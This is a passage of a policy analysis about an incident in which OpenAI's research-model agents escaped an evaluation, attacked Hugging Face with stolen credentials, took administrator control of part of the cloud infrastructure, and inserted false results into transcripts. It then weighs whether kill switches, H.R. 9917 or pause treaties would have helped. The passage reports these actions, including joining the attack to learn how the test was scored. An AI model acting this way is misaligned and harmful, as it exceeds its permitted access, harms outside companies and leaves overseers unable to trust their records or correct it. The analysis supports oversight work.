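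An alert on 19 July about later activity inside OpenAI's own network led to the discovery. Investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July and concluded that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and stopped the active tests that day. OpenAI reported that all work with the family of research models had ended by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been handling little traffic.

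The attack went unnoticed for nine days. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, the decision to stop took less than a day. Most of the stopping took three more days, and finding the last version took another six.

The outside investigation supports the account of what the agents did, but under its agreement with OpenAI it did not cover the company's safeguards or response. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the dates of the alerts and for the decision on 27 June, though it had little to gain from inventing a decision that looks so bad in hindsight.

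### What a cutoff or an in-lab stop would have changed

A compute cutoff could have ended the attack at once, because all the agents depended on models running on OpenAI's research chips. But on 11 July nobody who could have ordered a cutoff knew that OpenAI's agents were involved, so a keep-alive licence would have renewed as usual, whether it lasted a minute or a week.

The agents' access to OpenAI's systems is a better reason to have an independent cutoff. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud infrastructure. If they had also been able to disable an internal stop command, someone would have needed a way to cut off the chips from outside. OpenAI managed without an outside cutoff in this case, and using one would have interrupted every other job on the same chips.

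An in-lab shutdown could have done more, because OpenAI had information weeks before the attack. Control Room didn't exist yet, but a faster switch alone would have changed little on 27 June, because the people on call had decided against stopping the run. It would have been more useful after 20 July, when a complete register of jobs might have helped OpenAI find the last version of the model sooner.

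The company's new 30-minute rule for unresolved serious alerts addresses the decision more directly. The June alert was correct, as agents were scanning the network. The rule would therefore have favoured a pause if OpenAI had rated the alert as serious enough, but OpenAI might have given a scan inside the network a lower rating.

OpenAI is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond in time. On 27 June, however, staff did respond, and they decided to continue.

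A stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had kept the tests off until it understood how the agents were working together. When OpenAI interrupted the tests after 5 July, it resumed them two days later, before it knew this. OpenAI's newer monitors might also have raised an alert in time during the July tests, as its replay of the incident suggests, but staff would still have had to act on it.

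The agents also tried to interfere with the records that monitors need. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately inserted false results into more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The false results that the investigators saw were crude tests and easy to spot, and the agents failed to alter the original transcripts from that period. A more capable model might do better, which is a reason to compare transcripts with records that agents can't reach.

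### Would H.R. 9917 have applied?

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before the current session ends. But the bill might not have covered the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), because the breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The second feature may be harder to overcome, because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, and the bill probably doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to outsiders, so the government might have had authority over that model if it also met the revenue test. An order limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would have left about 95 per cent of the activity unaffected.

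The bill's exclusion for testing would also have been disputed. OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once agents reached the internet, so the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the definition of red-teaming.

The exclusion also covers "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have relied on those words instead. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets certain conditions, including a controlled environment, which implies that other structured testing can qualify for the exclusion without meeting them. OpenAI's tests were structured. The agents' reasoning would also have helped the company's case, because their most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored.

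The bill excludes testing twice, once from all covered incidents and again in the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, so a court could not easily treat the exclusion as an oversight. That would have made it harder for the government to argue that Congress did not mean to exempt a real attack on another company just because it started in a laboratory.

If the government had won on both points, the attack would probably have counted as a loss-of-control scenario, and the false records might have counted as concealment. The government would have found it harder to show the $100 million of damage that the bill requires for an incident based on economic harm.

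The bill's 15-day reporting deadline would still have limited its effect. OpenAI became aware of its agents' role on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report the incident. By then it had already stopped the tests and the model. Even if the 15 days had run from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

The bill might have helped indirectly, because a company that had to be able to stop inference might have had a tool ready in July that could find every running version of the model. But that duty probably wouldn't have covered the research model either.

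### A pause would have had to come first

A pause agreement could have prevented the breach if it had stopped OpenAI from training the research model. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was presumably far above the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft treaty. But the agreement would have had to take effect before OpenAI finished training the model, when no incident like this had become public.

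A pause that began on 1 July would probably have come too late to prevent the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running the models they already had. A treaty could also restrict the use of unreleased models, but inspectors would then have to monitor what companies did inside their own networks as well as how much they trained.

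The American bill to ban superintelligence goes further. Its pause on advanced development would bar companies from training or modifying systems that used at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and from deploying unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause might have prevented the July tests, depending on whether running a model in a company's own test environment counts as deployment.

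An agreement to slow development without halting it could lead to more tests of this kind. If companies had to measure how dangerous each model was before training the next, they would need evaluations much like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from, so the agreement would also have to set rules for isolating and monitoring models under test.
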